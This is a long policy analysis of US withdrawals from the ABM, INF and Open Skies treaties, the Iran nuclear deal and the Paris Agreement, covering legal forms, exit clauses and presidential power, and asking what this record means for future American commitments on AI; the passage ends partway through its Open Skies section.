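# United States withdrawals from arms control and international agreements, 2002–2025, and what they imply for American AI commitments

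## How the United States makes and leaves international commitments

Between 2002 and 2025 the United States left several international agreements that earlier presidents had made. In 2002 it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defenses against long-range missiles. In 2018 it left the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (the Iran nuclear deal), in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. In 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. In 2020 it left the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets members fly surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. It also gave notice in 2019 that it would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, later rejoined, and gave notice again in 2025.

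The United States would make any promise to limit AI systems, or to open them to inspection, through the same constitutional processes as earlier agreements, and a later president could try to undo it in the same ways. How a president could do so would depend partly on the promise's legal form.

### Three legal forms

In international law a treaty is any binding agreement between states, but in American law the word usually means an agreement made under Article II of the Constitution. The president's officials negotiate and sign such a treaty, two thirds of the senators present consent, and the president ratifies it. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent. A president who will not accept those conditions cannot ratify the treaty (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*).

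An executive agreement binds the United States under international law just as an Article II treaty does, but it does not require a two-thirds Senate vote. Commentators cited by Mulligan estimate that more than 90 percent of American international agreements take this form. The president's authority to make one usually comes from an ordinary law, which needs only simple majorities in both houses of Congress. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement this way. Sometimes the authority comes from an older treaty, as it did for the naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Sometimes the president relies on constitutional powers alone to make a sole executive agreement, such as the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. The Paris Agreement does not fit neatly into these categories. The Obama administration joined it without a vote in either house, arguing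 in part that existing law already let it carry out its commitments.

A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not binding under international law. The standard example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states made pledges on borders and human rights. The Obama administration considered the Iran nuclear deal a political commitment too. Presidents claim the power to make such promises without congressional approval. The Senate objected as early as 1969, when it resolved that a "national commitment" required action by the legislature as well as the president, but the resolution had no legal force.

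No court has set a test for which international commitments need which legal form. The State Department tells its officials to weigh eight factors, including the risk to the nation as a whole, past practice, Congress's preference and the agreement's intended duration. Arms control agreements have usually gone to the Senate, which has declared more than once that it will consider militarily significant limits on American forces only as Article II treaties. But practice has varied, as with two arms agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, went to the Senate for a two-thirds vote, while the SALT I Interim Agreement, a five-year limit on offensive missiles, went through both houses as ordinary legislation.

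Ending a commitment can take fewer people than making one. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* reports general agreement that a president can end sole executive agreements and political commitments alone, just as a president can make them alone. Where Congress authorized an agreement, its law may set conditions for leaving. The 1948 law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization, for example, provides for a year's notice. The Constitution has no provision for ending Article II treaties. Presidents have mostly ended them without a vote in Congress since the early twentieth century, although some members of Congress dispute their right to do so.

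The Senate's two-thirds vote therefore makes a treaty hard to join but not correspondingly hard to leave. Ratification is evidence of broad support at the time, but that support may be gone when a later president wants to leave.

### Withdrawal and its neighbors

Withdrawal means leaving an agreement by the procedure it provides. In December 2001 the United States gave the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required, and in June 2002 it ceased to be a party. Several other things look similar in a headline but differ in law:

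- Breach is a violation by a state that is still a party. The Soviet Union kept up an offensive biological weapons program after joining the convention that banned such weapons, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.
- Suspension is a halt in performance by a state that has not left. The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty in February 2019, six months before its withdrawal took effect.
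- Expiry is the end of an agreement on a date fixed in advance. The SALT I Interim Agreement reached the end of its five-year term in 1977.
- Refusal to ratify means that a state never becomes a party at all. The Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999.

The international rules for leaving treaties come mainly from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States never ratified it, but the executive branch generally treats it as a statement of customary international law. Under the convention, a state may leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no terms for leaving, a state is presumed to have no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state that leaves under one of those exceptions must give at least twelve months' notice.

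A state may also leave a treaty because of a material breach, which the convention defines as either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty on that ground, use the withdrawal clause, or do both. The United States did both in 2019, when it accused Russia of fielding a banned missile. *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) reports that Washington set the suspension and the formal notice of withdrawal for the same day.

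The law professor Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that scholars had too often treated withdrawal as a form of breach, as though a state could only cooperate or defect. A state that withdraws does so publicly and according to the rules, and it remains answerable for any violations it committed before the exit took effect. It also faces different sanctions and reputational damage from a state that breaches. Helfer acknowledged that withdrawal can still do harm by discrediting the agreement in the eyes of others.

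Counting exits from unratified agreements together with exits from ratified treaties can make the American record look worse than it is, or at least different. Koh's *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* lists exits that the first Trump administration announced from 2017 on, including the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact that the United States had signed but never ratified. Other governments can learn something about American politics when the United States backs out of a signature, but that is not the same evidence as its leaving a treaty after thirty years of membership.

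### Why arms treaties contain a way out

Nearly all arms control treaties contain a withdrawal clause, and the wording hardly changes. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a study of what makes arms agreements last, finds the same formula in the INF Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons and several others. A party may leave if it concludes that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. Lawyers call this a supreme-interests clause. The leaving state must notify the other parties, identify the events, and wait before the withdrawal takes effect.

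Helfer points out that most treaties outside arms control do not require a state to give a reason for withdrawing. Arms control treaties do, but they let the withdrawing state judge whether its reason is good enough. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* discusses the argument that a state must make this judgment in good faith. Good faith is a legal limit, but a weak one where no court can review the decision.

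Governments write exit clauses into binding treaties because the future is uncertain. A government that limits its weapons cannot know what its rival or a third country will build over the next twenty years. Without a way out, a cautious government would either refuse to sign or accept only limits that barely constrain it. Helfer compares the exit clause to an insurance policy, which lets states promise more at the start because they can leave if the agreement turns out badly. A state that can no longer accept the rules can also use the clause to withdraw instead of quietly breaking them.

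The drawback of allowing withdrawal is that a state could take the benefits of an agreement and leave as soon as it saw an advantage. Notice periods exist largely to prevent this. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains how a long wait between notice and exit makes sudden opportunism less attractive in environmental treaties. In arms control, the delay also gives the other side time to adjust its forces or bargain while the limits still hold. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted in the European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, requires three months' notice. The INF and Open Skies treaties required six. The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) dates the American notice of withdrawal from Open Skies to 22 May 2020 and the exit to 22 November.

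Some agreements also have a waiting period, during which no party may give notice of withdrawal. The Paris Agreement has a three-year waiting period, followed by a one-year notice period, according to *United States of America* (2025), the United Nations' formal notification of the second American withdrawal. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that treaties that must deal with enforcement problems tend to have longer notice periods, while those that must deal with a government's temptation to break its own earlier promise tend to have longer waiting periods, as Helfer (2019) reports in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*.

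Negotiators also seem to take domestic politics into account. Huikuri and Shim (2025), in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*, argue that exit clauses in investment treaties depend on domestic uncertainty as well as on doubts about the other side. Investment treaties differ greatly from missile treaties, but the point about domestic uncertainty applies beyond investment.

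A notice period can also extend beyond a president's term, giving a successor time to cancel the withdrawal. In 2020 the Trump administration gave a year's notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, and President Biden revoked it on his first day in office, before the withdrawal took effect. That reversal lasted until Trump returned to office and gave notice again in January 2025.

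*The Irreversibility Paradox* compares six arms agreements and concludes, somewhat to its authors' surprise, that the more flexible ones proved more resilient. Six cases chosen for their variety cannot settle whether an easy exit makes an agreement fragile, and the study is presented as a first cut. Still, the finding is some reason not to treat a withdrawal clause alone as a sign that a party will withdraw.

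### The five agreements

The five agreements cover all three legal forms. The Paris Agreement takes two rows because the United States joined it twice.

| Agreement | Made | President who made it | Legal form | Stated ground for leaving | Notice | Effective | President who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 26 May 1972 | Nixon, Republican | Article II treaty | Threats from ballistic missiles and weapons of mass destruction held or sought by other states and non-state groups | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | G. W. Bush, Republican |
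| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | Reagan, Republican | Article II treaty | Russian violation of the missile ban | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Trump, Republican |
| Open Skies Treaty | 24 March 1992 | G. H. W. Bush, Republican | Article II treaty | Russian violations, including limits on flights over its territory | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Trump, Republican |
| Iran nuclear deal | 14 July 2015 | Obama, Democrat | Political commitment | Time limits on key restrictions; no limits on missiles or on Iran's regional conduct | None required; announced 8 May 2018 | 8 May 2018, with sanctions returning in stages to November | Trump, Republican |
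| Paris Agreement, first exit | 12 December 2015 | Obama, Democrat | Executive agreement | Unfair economic burden on the United States | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | Trump, Republican |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | Rejoined 20 January 2021 | Biden, Democrat | Executive agreement | Conflict with American economic interests and misuse of taxpayers' money | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | Trump, Republican |

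### From the record to a prediction

Two days after Trump announced the exit from the Iran deal, the journal Ethics & International Affairs published a short essay, *American Reliability* (2018). "What one president did with the pen, another has undone," the essay observed, and it warned North Korea that any bargain with Trump outside the treaty process would last only as long as his presidency. It attributed the problem to the loss of a bipartisan consensus on foreign policy and to presidents' growing reliance on agreements that the Senate never approved. That explanation fits the Iran deal well but fits the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties less well, since the Senate had approved all three.

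Applied to AI, this line of thought becomes an argument with four premises:

1. The United States leaves agreements it has made.
2. Partisan turnover, the transfer of the presidency from one party to the other, drives the exits.
3. Rivals judge future American promises by past American exits.
4. An AI agreement would resemble the agreements that the United States left.

The conclusion is that American commitments on AI would not last.

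Each premise could be false on its own, and the effect on the argument would differ. Six exits don't establish a rate, so the first premise depends on how many comparable agreements the United States has kept. If the second is false, exits may still be common, but a change of party would be a poor guide to when they happen. Republican presidents left all five agreements in the table, including three that Republican presidents had made. The third premise concerns credibility, which is how likely others think a promise is to be kept, rather than durability, which is how long it is kept. A rival could distrust an American commitment that would have held for decades, or rely on one that was about to end. The fourth could be false even if the other three were true, because an agreement on AI might take a different legal form from the agreements in the table, or give later presidents stronger reasons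 to stay.

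## Leaving under a treaty's own terms: ABM and INF

The United States left both the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty under their supreme-interests clauses, giving the required six months' notice each time. In 2019 the Trump administration justified leaving the INF Treaty by arguing that Russia had been violating it for years, whereas the Bush administration did not accuse Russia of violating the ABM Treaty in 2001. Other governments could therefore draw different lessons from the two cases about how much an American promise is worth.

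### What the ABM Treaty banned

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against long-range ballistic missiles. Each could protect two small areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area per country. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Neither country could deploy its permitted systems abroad or transfer them to other states, including allies.

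The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defenses to preserve mutual deterrence. If each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither had anything to gain by striking first. A nationwide defense threatened that balance in two ways. The other side might build more missiles to overwhelm the defense, which would then need more interceptors. And in a crisis, a government with such a defense might hope to destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and intercept the few that survived. Its enemy, fearing this, would have a reason to fire early. In the treaty's preamble, the parties agreed that limiting defenses would help curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war.

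### The case for leaving

By the late 1990s the American debate was mostly about stopping a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea or Iraq. *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control*, Kile's review of 2001 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a gradual consensus in Washington that the country needed some such defense. In 1999 Congress voted overwhelmingly to deploy one "as soon as is technologically possible." To stay within the treaty, President Clinton asked Russia for amendments allowing 100 interceptors at a single site in Alaska, but Russia did not agree.

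The Bush administration wanted a larger system with several layers, and its officials gave different reasons for it. Some argued that the threat of retaliation might not deter the leader of a small hostile state. Others thought such leaders could probably be deterred, but worried that one of them might start a regional war, believing the United States would not risk losing a city to intervene. They argued that even an unproven defense would make starting such a war less attractive and leave the United States freer to act. Officials also hoped that defenses would discourage other states from acquiring long-range missiles.

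A Pentagon report completed in August 2000 concluded that the technology was too immature for anyone to judge how well the system would work or when it could be deployed. Two interception tests failed in 2000 and two succeeded in 2001, but critics pointed out that the mock warheads carried radio beacons that helped the interceptors find them. The administration responded by planning many more tests, of more kinds, which brought it into conflict with the treaty well before it had anything to deploy.

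Senior officials already doubted that the ABM Treaty was worth keeping. They objected to its limits on testing and regarded it as a relic of the Cold War, but for most of 2001 they had not settled how and when to leave it. In June, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told NATO allies that planned tests would soon be "bumping up" against the treaty and said the administration would go ahead with them anyway. In August, John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, reportedly told Russian officials that they had until November to join the United States in withdrawing. The White House denied that this was an ultimatum. In October, Rumsfeld reportedly postponed three tracking tests that would have violated the treaty.

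The administration had considered tests that would have put the United States in breach, but it postponed them until it had a lawful way out. This case fits well with Helfer's argument that exit clauses give states an alternative to quiet violation.

The two governments looked for a compromise. Bush and Putin met in Slovenia in June 2001 and in Genoa in July, where they linked talks on defenses to talks on cutting offensive weapons. By September Russia's defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, was saying Russia could accept changes to the treaty that preserved its central ban on a national missile defense. The talks reportedly broke down in November over testing. Russia wanted to discuss the American test program item by item, and the administration feared this would give Moscow a veto over the tests.

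According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, Putin later said that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty but that the Americans would discuss only a joint withdrawal. Rumsfeld said the United States had made a number of proposals, but he admitted that the two sides had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a basis on which to withdraw jointly. That makes it hard to describe the exit as a last resort after attempts at amendment had failed. The Clinton administration had tried seriously to amend the treaty, but the Bush administration mostly wanted Russia to join it in withdrawing.

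### The note of 13 December 2001

The United States gave notice of its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in a diplomatic note of a few paragraphs, sent to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine on 13 December 2001. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the note. Article XV, the treaty's supreme-interests clause, let a party leave "if it decides" that extraordinary events had jeopardized those interests, so the note had to name such events.

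The American government gave the following reasons. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and relations with Russia were now cooperative. Since 1972, however, several states and non-state groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction, and some were prepared to use them against the United States. Several states were also developing long-range missiles. The United States had therefore concluded that it must develop, test and deploy defenses for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies.

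The note contains no complaint about Russia's conduct. The "extraordinary events" were trends that had built up over three decades, almost entirely in other countries, so Russia could not have saved the treaty by complying more carefully. Putin disputed the American reasoning. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin takes high road over ABM pact withdrawal* reports his argument that the treaty dealt with strategic ballistic missiles, which neither terrorists nor rogue states had or were likely to get. He turned out to be wrong about North Korea, which tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, but in 2001 he had a fair point that the danger was still mostly a forecast.

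It made no legal difference who was right, because the clause left that judgment to the United States.

The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. In his *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2002), Bush asked Congress to fund his missile defense request in full and promised to work with allies on missile defense, cooperation that the treaty had forbidden. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote in a newspaper article the next day that construction of interceptor silos in Alaska would begin on 15 June. The notice period had delayed the program until then. The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002) reprints Wolfowitz's article alongside that week's official statements.

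### Russia's first response

Putin responded on the day of the announcement, in a statement that Russia's ambassador circulated at the United Nations (Lavrov, 2001, *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*). He accepted that the treaty gave each party the right to withdraw and said the American move had not surprised him. He called it a mistake but said he was completely confident that it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to get past missile defenses. In its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001), the White House welcomed these remarks and agreed with them.

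Earlier in the year, Putin and other senior officials had warned that a unilateral exit could bring down more than 30 other agreements, but no such collapse followed. Russian ministers rejected calls to put several warheads on the Topol-M, a new single-warhead missile, and Sergei Ivanov called it "senseless" to waste money on an arms race. When the withdrawal took effect, he told reporters that there was no need to retaliate because the American defense existed "in virtual space, not in reality," according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2002).

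This restraint is weak evidence that Russia thought the exit acceptable, because Russia could do little about it. Its nuclear forces were shrinking for lack of money. Kile argues that Putin gave priority to economic growth and good relations with the United States, and may have expected a treaty on offensive weapons in return for his mild reaction. The Arms Control Association suggests that Moscow also did not expect the United States to deploy a national missile defense soon. The mood was worse below the top level of government. The Russian defense analyst Alexander Golts said that Russians had lost their last chance to pretend that they were America's equals. Alexei Arbatov, a senior member of the Russian parliament's defense committee, predicted that the decision would strengthen groups that argued the United States could not be trusted.

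Russia made one formal reply, declaring on 14 June 2002 that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. That treaty, which Russia and the United States had signed in 1993, would have limited each country to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based intercontinental missiles with more than one warhead. Such missiles are dangerous in a crisis because they are powerful and vulnerable, which tempts each side to use its own early and to target the other's first.

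Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, judged Russia's declaration more symbolic than substantive, because START II had never entered into force. When Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, it made entry into force conditional on American approval of a 1997 package of agreements, some of which clarified the ABM Treaty. The United States never approved the package, so START II was already unlikely to take effect before Bush took office, and the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty ended its remaining chances. This was still a loss for the United States, which had regarded START II's ban on multiple-warhead missiles as a major achievement. Russia could now keep its old missiles of that type in service longer.

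Meanwhile, Bush and Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002, in which each country promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. Bush had been willing to make the cuts without a binding agreement, but Putin had asked for one in the same statement in which he regretted the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The new treaty was limited, since it let each side choose which weapons to cut and had no inspection system of its own. It relied on the one in the START treaty of 1991, which was due to expire in 2009.

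### Did the exit cause Russia's new weapons?

Putin later gave a different account of the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. On 1 March 2018 he presented new strategic weapons to the Russian parliament and described them as Russia's answer to the withdrawal and to the missile defenses that followed. They included a heavy missile called Sarmat, a hypersonic glider called Avangard, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

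On the day in 2001 that the United States announced it would leave the ABM Treaty, PBS (2001) quoted Senator Carl Levin, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, who said a unilateral exit would probably set off a cycle of action and reaction in offensive and defensive weapons. Wolfowitz wrote in June 2002 that he was fully confident the withdrawal would not cause an arms race with Russia.

The weapons offer some support for Putin's account. A glider maneuvers on its way to the target, a cruise missile can approach from an unexpected direction, and an underwater drone avoids missile defenses altogether. Russia would have had much less use for these weapons against an undefended country. The 16-year delay doesn't disprove his account, since Russia had little money in 2002. Some Russian conservatives already feared in 2001 that America's defenses would keep growing while Russia's forces kept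 shrinking.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank sympathetic to missile defense, argues that American defenses have not started arms races and that American restraint has not led opponents to stop building. The ABM Treaty is its first case, and some of the history supports its argument. Despite the hopes in the treaty's preamble, the Soviet Union kept expanding its strategic forces for years after 1972. Some of the weapons Putin displayed also had older origins. Soviet engineers began work on a gliding warhead in the 1980s, while the ABM Treaty was still in force, in response to President Reagan's plans for a missile shield. Sarmat was to replace the SS-18, a Soviet missile that was already aging in 2002.

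The small size of the American defense further weakens the causal claim. In 2018 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for use against long-range missiles, while Russia had well over a thousand deployed strategic warheads. The ABM Treaty would have allowed the United States 100 interceptors at a single permitted site, and Clinton's proposed amendments would have allowed 100 in Alaska. The United States built fewer than either would have permitted. But withdrawal removed the limits on where interceptors could go and how many could be added later, so Russian planners had to consider what the United States might have in 2030 as well as what it had in 2018.

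The exit probably strengthened Russia's existing motive and gave Putin a useful public justification. Russia would likely have built at least some of these weapons anyway, so the case doesn't show that leaving a treaty starts an arms race. But we can't conclude from the quiet summer of 2002 that leaving did no harm, because the feared consequences would have taken years to appear.

### The dispute over the INF Treaty

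The INF Treaty had its origins in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile that could reach most NATO countries but not the United States. European governments worried that Washington would not risk its own cities to defend theirs. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. In the 1987 treaty, the two countries agreed to give up all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, conventional as well as nuclear, which was more than most people had expected. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, or 2,692 in all.

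The INF Treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it let each side test those missiles on land from a fixed launcher used only for tests. The United States accused Russia of exploiting this exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out the account that Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave in November 2018. In his account, Russia first tested a cruise missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometers, where the ban began. That was lawful if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometers. Each flight might have passed as legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile, land-based missile of a kind that the treaty banned.

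This would also explain why the United States took so long to make the accusation. The tests began in 2008, but Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, testified that the United States only realized later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. The Obama administration mentioned its concerns to Congress in late 2011, raised them with Russia in 2013 and published its finding in July 2014. Some senators suspected that it had kept quiet at first to protect New START while the Senate was considering it. The State Department repeated the finding every year, and in late 2017, after Russia had started to deploy the missile, the Trump administration identified it by its Russian name, the 9M729.

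Russia first complained that the United States had given no details. After Washington published the missile's name, Russia acknowledged the missile but denied that it could fly far enough to break the treaty. Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said it was an upgraded version of an existing short-range missile and had flown less than 480 kilometers in a maximum-range test in September 2017.

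That test could not settle the matter, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover in its standard design until it ran out of fuel, and a test flight can be shorter than that. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés and said that its extra length made room for a larger warhead and guidance system. Officials from the United States and other NATO countries stayed away because they regarded the event as a publicity exercise. American officials added that displaying a canister could not show how far the missile could fly.

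The United States never published the data behind its finding, so outsiders had to choose between two governments' accounts of secret tests. More evidence came out in 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia was using the 9M729 against his country. A second Ukrainian official counted 23 launches since August, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Ukrainska Pravda (2025), citing a military source, reported that one of them, on 5 October, had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. A flight of more than twice the treaty's limit fits the American finding much better than the Russian denial, although Ukraine is not a neutral source and Russia could have improved the missile after 2019.

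Russia made accusations of its own, all of which the United States rejected. The most serious concerned the Mk-41 launcher, which the United States had installed at a missile defense site in Romania. American warships fire cruise missiles from launchers of the same family. Russia argued that if the launchers in Romania could do the same, the treaty banned them. The United States answered that they could fire only defensive interceptors, which the treaty allowed.

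Russia's complaint looked less contrived after the treaty ended. The Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis* (2019) notes that on 18 August 2019 the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometers, reportedly from a mobile Mk-41 launcher. The test showed that a Mk-41 could fire such a missile from land, as Russia had feared, though it did not prove that the launchers in Romania had the necessary equipment or software.

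### From accusation to exit

For more than four years the American response to the violation was to stay in the treaty. The Obama administration thought that the treaty still served American and allied interests and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. At first the Trump administration took much the same line. In December 2017, after a review, it announced a combination of diplomacy, economic measures against organizations involved in building the missile, and research on an American equivalent that would stop short of violating the treaty. It promised to drop the military and economic steps if Russia complied. Then, on 20 October 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave. The rest followed quickly:

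- On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply.
- On 15 January 2019 the two sides met in Geneva. Russia reportedly offered to display the missile if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment.
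- On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day.
- On 2 August 2019 the withdrawal took effect.

The suspension was lawful only if Russia had committed a material breach, which Russia denied, while the withdrawal depended on the United States' own judgment of its interests. *U.S. Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal* (Bugos, 2019) reports that Pompeo connected the two by arguing that Russia's noncompliance itself jeopardized America's supreme interests. A lawyer who doubted the evidence about the 9M729 could have challenged the suspension much more easily than the withdrawal.

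Suspension also freed the United States from the missile ban at once, whereas withdrawal alone would have left it bound for another six months while Russia kept its missiles. The United States was slow to use this freedom. On the day of the exit, Esper said in his *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (2019) that American missile programs were still in their early stages because the country had kept to the treaty so carefully.

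America's allies supported the exit, some reluctantly. NATO agreed that the treaty could not survive if only the United States obeyed it. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said that Europe was losing part of its security. NATO defense ministers had already confirmed that the alliance did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. The allies' support carries some weight as evidence, because their countries were within range of the missile and many of them had wanted to keep the treaty.

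### China and the question of motive

The United States had reasons for leaving besides Russia's violation. When Trump announced the decision, he also noted that China had never joined the treaty and was expanding its own force of intermediate-range missiles. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate in 2017 that the ban was making it harder to keep up with China. Bolton, who had become Trump's national security adviser, had called for withdrawal in 2014. He and others wanted missiles for use against both Russia and China.

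Opponents replied that the United States could already reach targets in Asia and Europe with missiles launched from ships and aircraft. They also doubted that allies would agree to host new land-based missiles. Esper said soon after the exit that he wanted to deploy some in Asia.

If China was the real reason for the withdrawal, Russia could not have saved the treaty by destroying its missiles. The formal American case depended entirely on Russia, and Washington did offer to stay if Russia complied, but it made the offer after five years of Russian denials, when Russia was unlikely to accept. Most plausibly, China's missiles made leaving attractive to the Pentagon, and Russia's violation allowed Washington to defend the decision to allies. The treaty might not have lasted indefinitely even if Russia had complied, but NATO probably would not have backed a withdrawal justified by China alone.

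### Leaving as an answer to a breach

Some people who accepted that Russia was cheating still thought withdrawal was the wrong response. Stephen Rademaker, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, told a House committee in 2014 that Russia might welcome it if the United States ended the treaty. Since Russia "so clearly wants out," he argued, it alone should bear the political consequences of ending it. The Congressional Research Service records similar reactions to Trump's decision to withdraw. Representatives Adam Smith and Jim Cooper complained that it would let Russia's violation go unpunished. Critics also feared that Russia would expand its deployments without any legal limit.

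Supporters answered that the United States had spent years trying to persuade Russia to comply, without success. They argued that an agreement only one side obeys is a bad deal for that side and leads other governments to think they can cheat safely. James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, had warned in 2017 that an unanswered violation could weaken other arms control agreements, though he also thought the missile gave Russia no significant military advantage.

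Both sides had a point, because they wanted different things. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty put the United States and Russia on an equal footing again but did not remove the 9M729. Putin announced that Russia would match any missiles the United States developed, and Russia kept the ones it had. A threat to leave a treaty can deter a violation only if the violator wants the treaty to survive, and by 2018 there was little sign that Russia valued this one enough to give up its missile.

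### Does using an exit clause break a promise?

A defender of the American record can argue that neither withdrawal broke a promise. The Soviet Union signed both treaties knowing that they contained exit clauses, which it had the same right to use. The United States had promised to observe the limits only until six months after it gave notice. In the ABM case it gave notice, stated its reasons and waited, and Putin acknowledged its right to leave. The argument is stronger for the INF Treaty, because Russia had very probably already broken it.

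The reply is that a party to either treaty could release itself, since it alone decided whether its supreme interests were in jeopardy. Both treaties were of unlimited duration, but the exit clause meant that each amounted to a promise to stay until six months after one side decided to leave. Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if the person making it is free not to keep it. On this view, the United States did not break its word by using the exit clause, but only because it had promised so little.

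A party to the ABM Treaty had to give reasons and wait six months before leaving. These requirements delayed the Bush administration somewhat and exposed its reasoning to criticism, but they were only a modest restraint on a government that had already made up its mind. When slow developments in third countries count as extraordinary events, almost any determined government could probably find some.

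The reply therefore has more force against the ABM exit than against the INF exit. Russia could probably have kept the INF Treaty alive for some time by giving up a missile it had agreed not to build. It had no comparable way to save the ABM Treaty, which ended because American policy changed, not because anyone had violated it. Complying with a treaty does not ensure that the United States will stay in it, though a government that looked only at the INF case might conclude that it does.

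In August 2019 Russia's foreign ministry accused the United States of setting out to destroy every international agreement that did not suit it. The accusation was self-serving with regard to the INF Treaty, since Russia had built the 9M729 missile. It was exaggerated with regard to the ABM exit, but Russia had accepted even looser withdrawal terms at the time in the Moscow Treaty, which allowed either side to leave on three months' notice without citing extraordinary events.

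## Whether Congress can stop a withdrawal: the Open Skies Treaty

Congress passed no law to keep the United States in the ABM or INF Treaty, but in December 2019 it passed one that would delay, though not prevent, withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. Five months later, the Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal and disregarded the required delay. Justice Department lawyers had advised that Congress had no power to make the president wait, and the Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) explains their reasoning. If they were right, Congress cannot make any treaty harder for a president to leave. That would matter to a foreign government negotiating over AI, which might otherwise ask for such a law as a guarantee.

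### What the treaty allowed

President Eisenhower proposed mutual reconnaissance flights in 1955, and President George H. W. Bush opened negotiations on a treaty in 1989. The Open Skies Treaty allowed members to fly unarmed aircraft at short notice over one another's entire territory to photograph military forces, and any member could obtain the images. It entered into force in 2002 and had 34 members by 2020.

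The United States never expected to learn much from the Open Skies Treaty. The Senate consented to it in 1993 even though the Foreign Relations Committee predicted only "marginal direct benefit," since satellites already collected better information, and the Armed Services Committee doubted that the treaty's observation flights were worth the money.

America's allies had more to gain from the treaty. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions*, report that most Canadian and European flights went over Russia. Several countries could share one flight, which helped allies without suitable aircraft. A small country could therefore see Russian deployments for itself instead of relying on what Washington chose to share.

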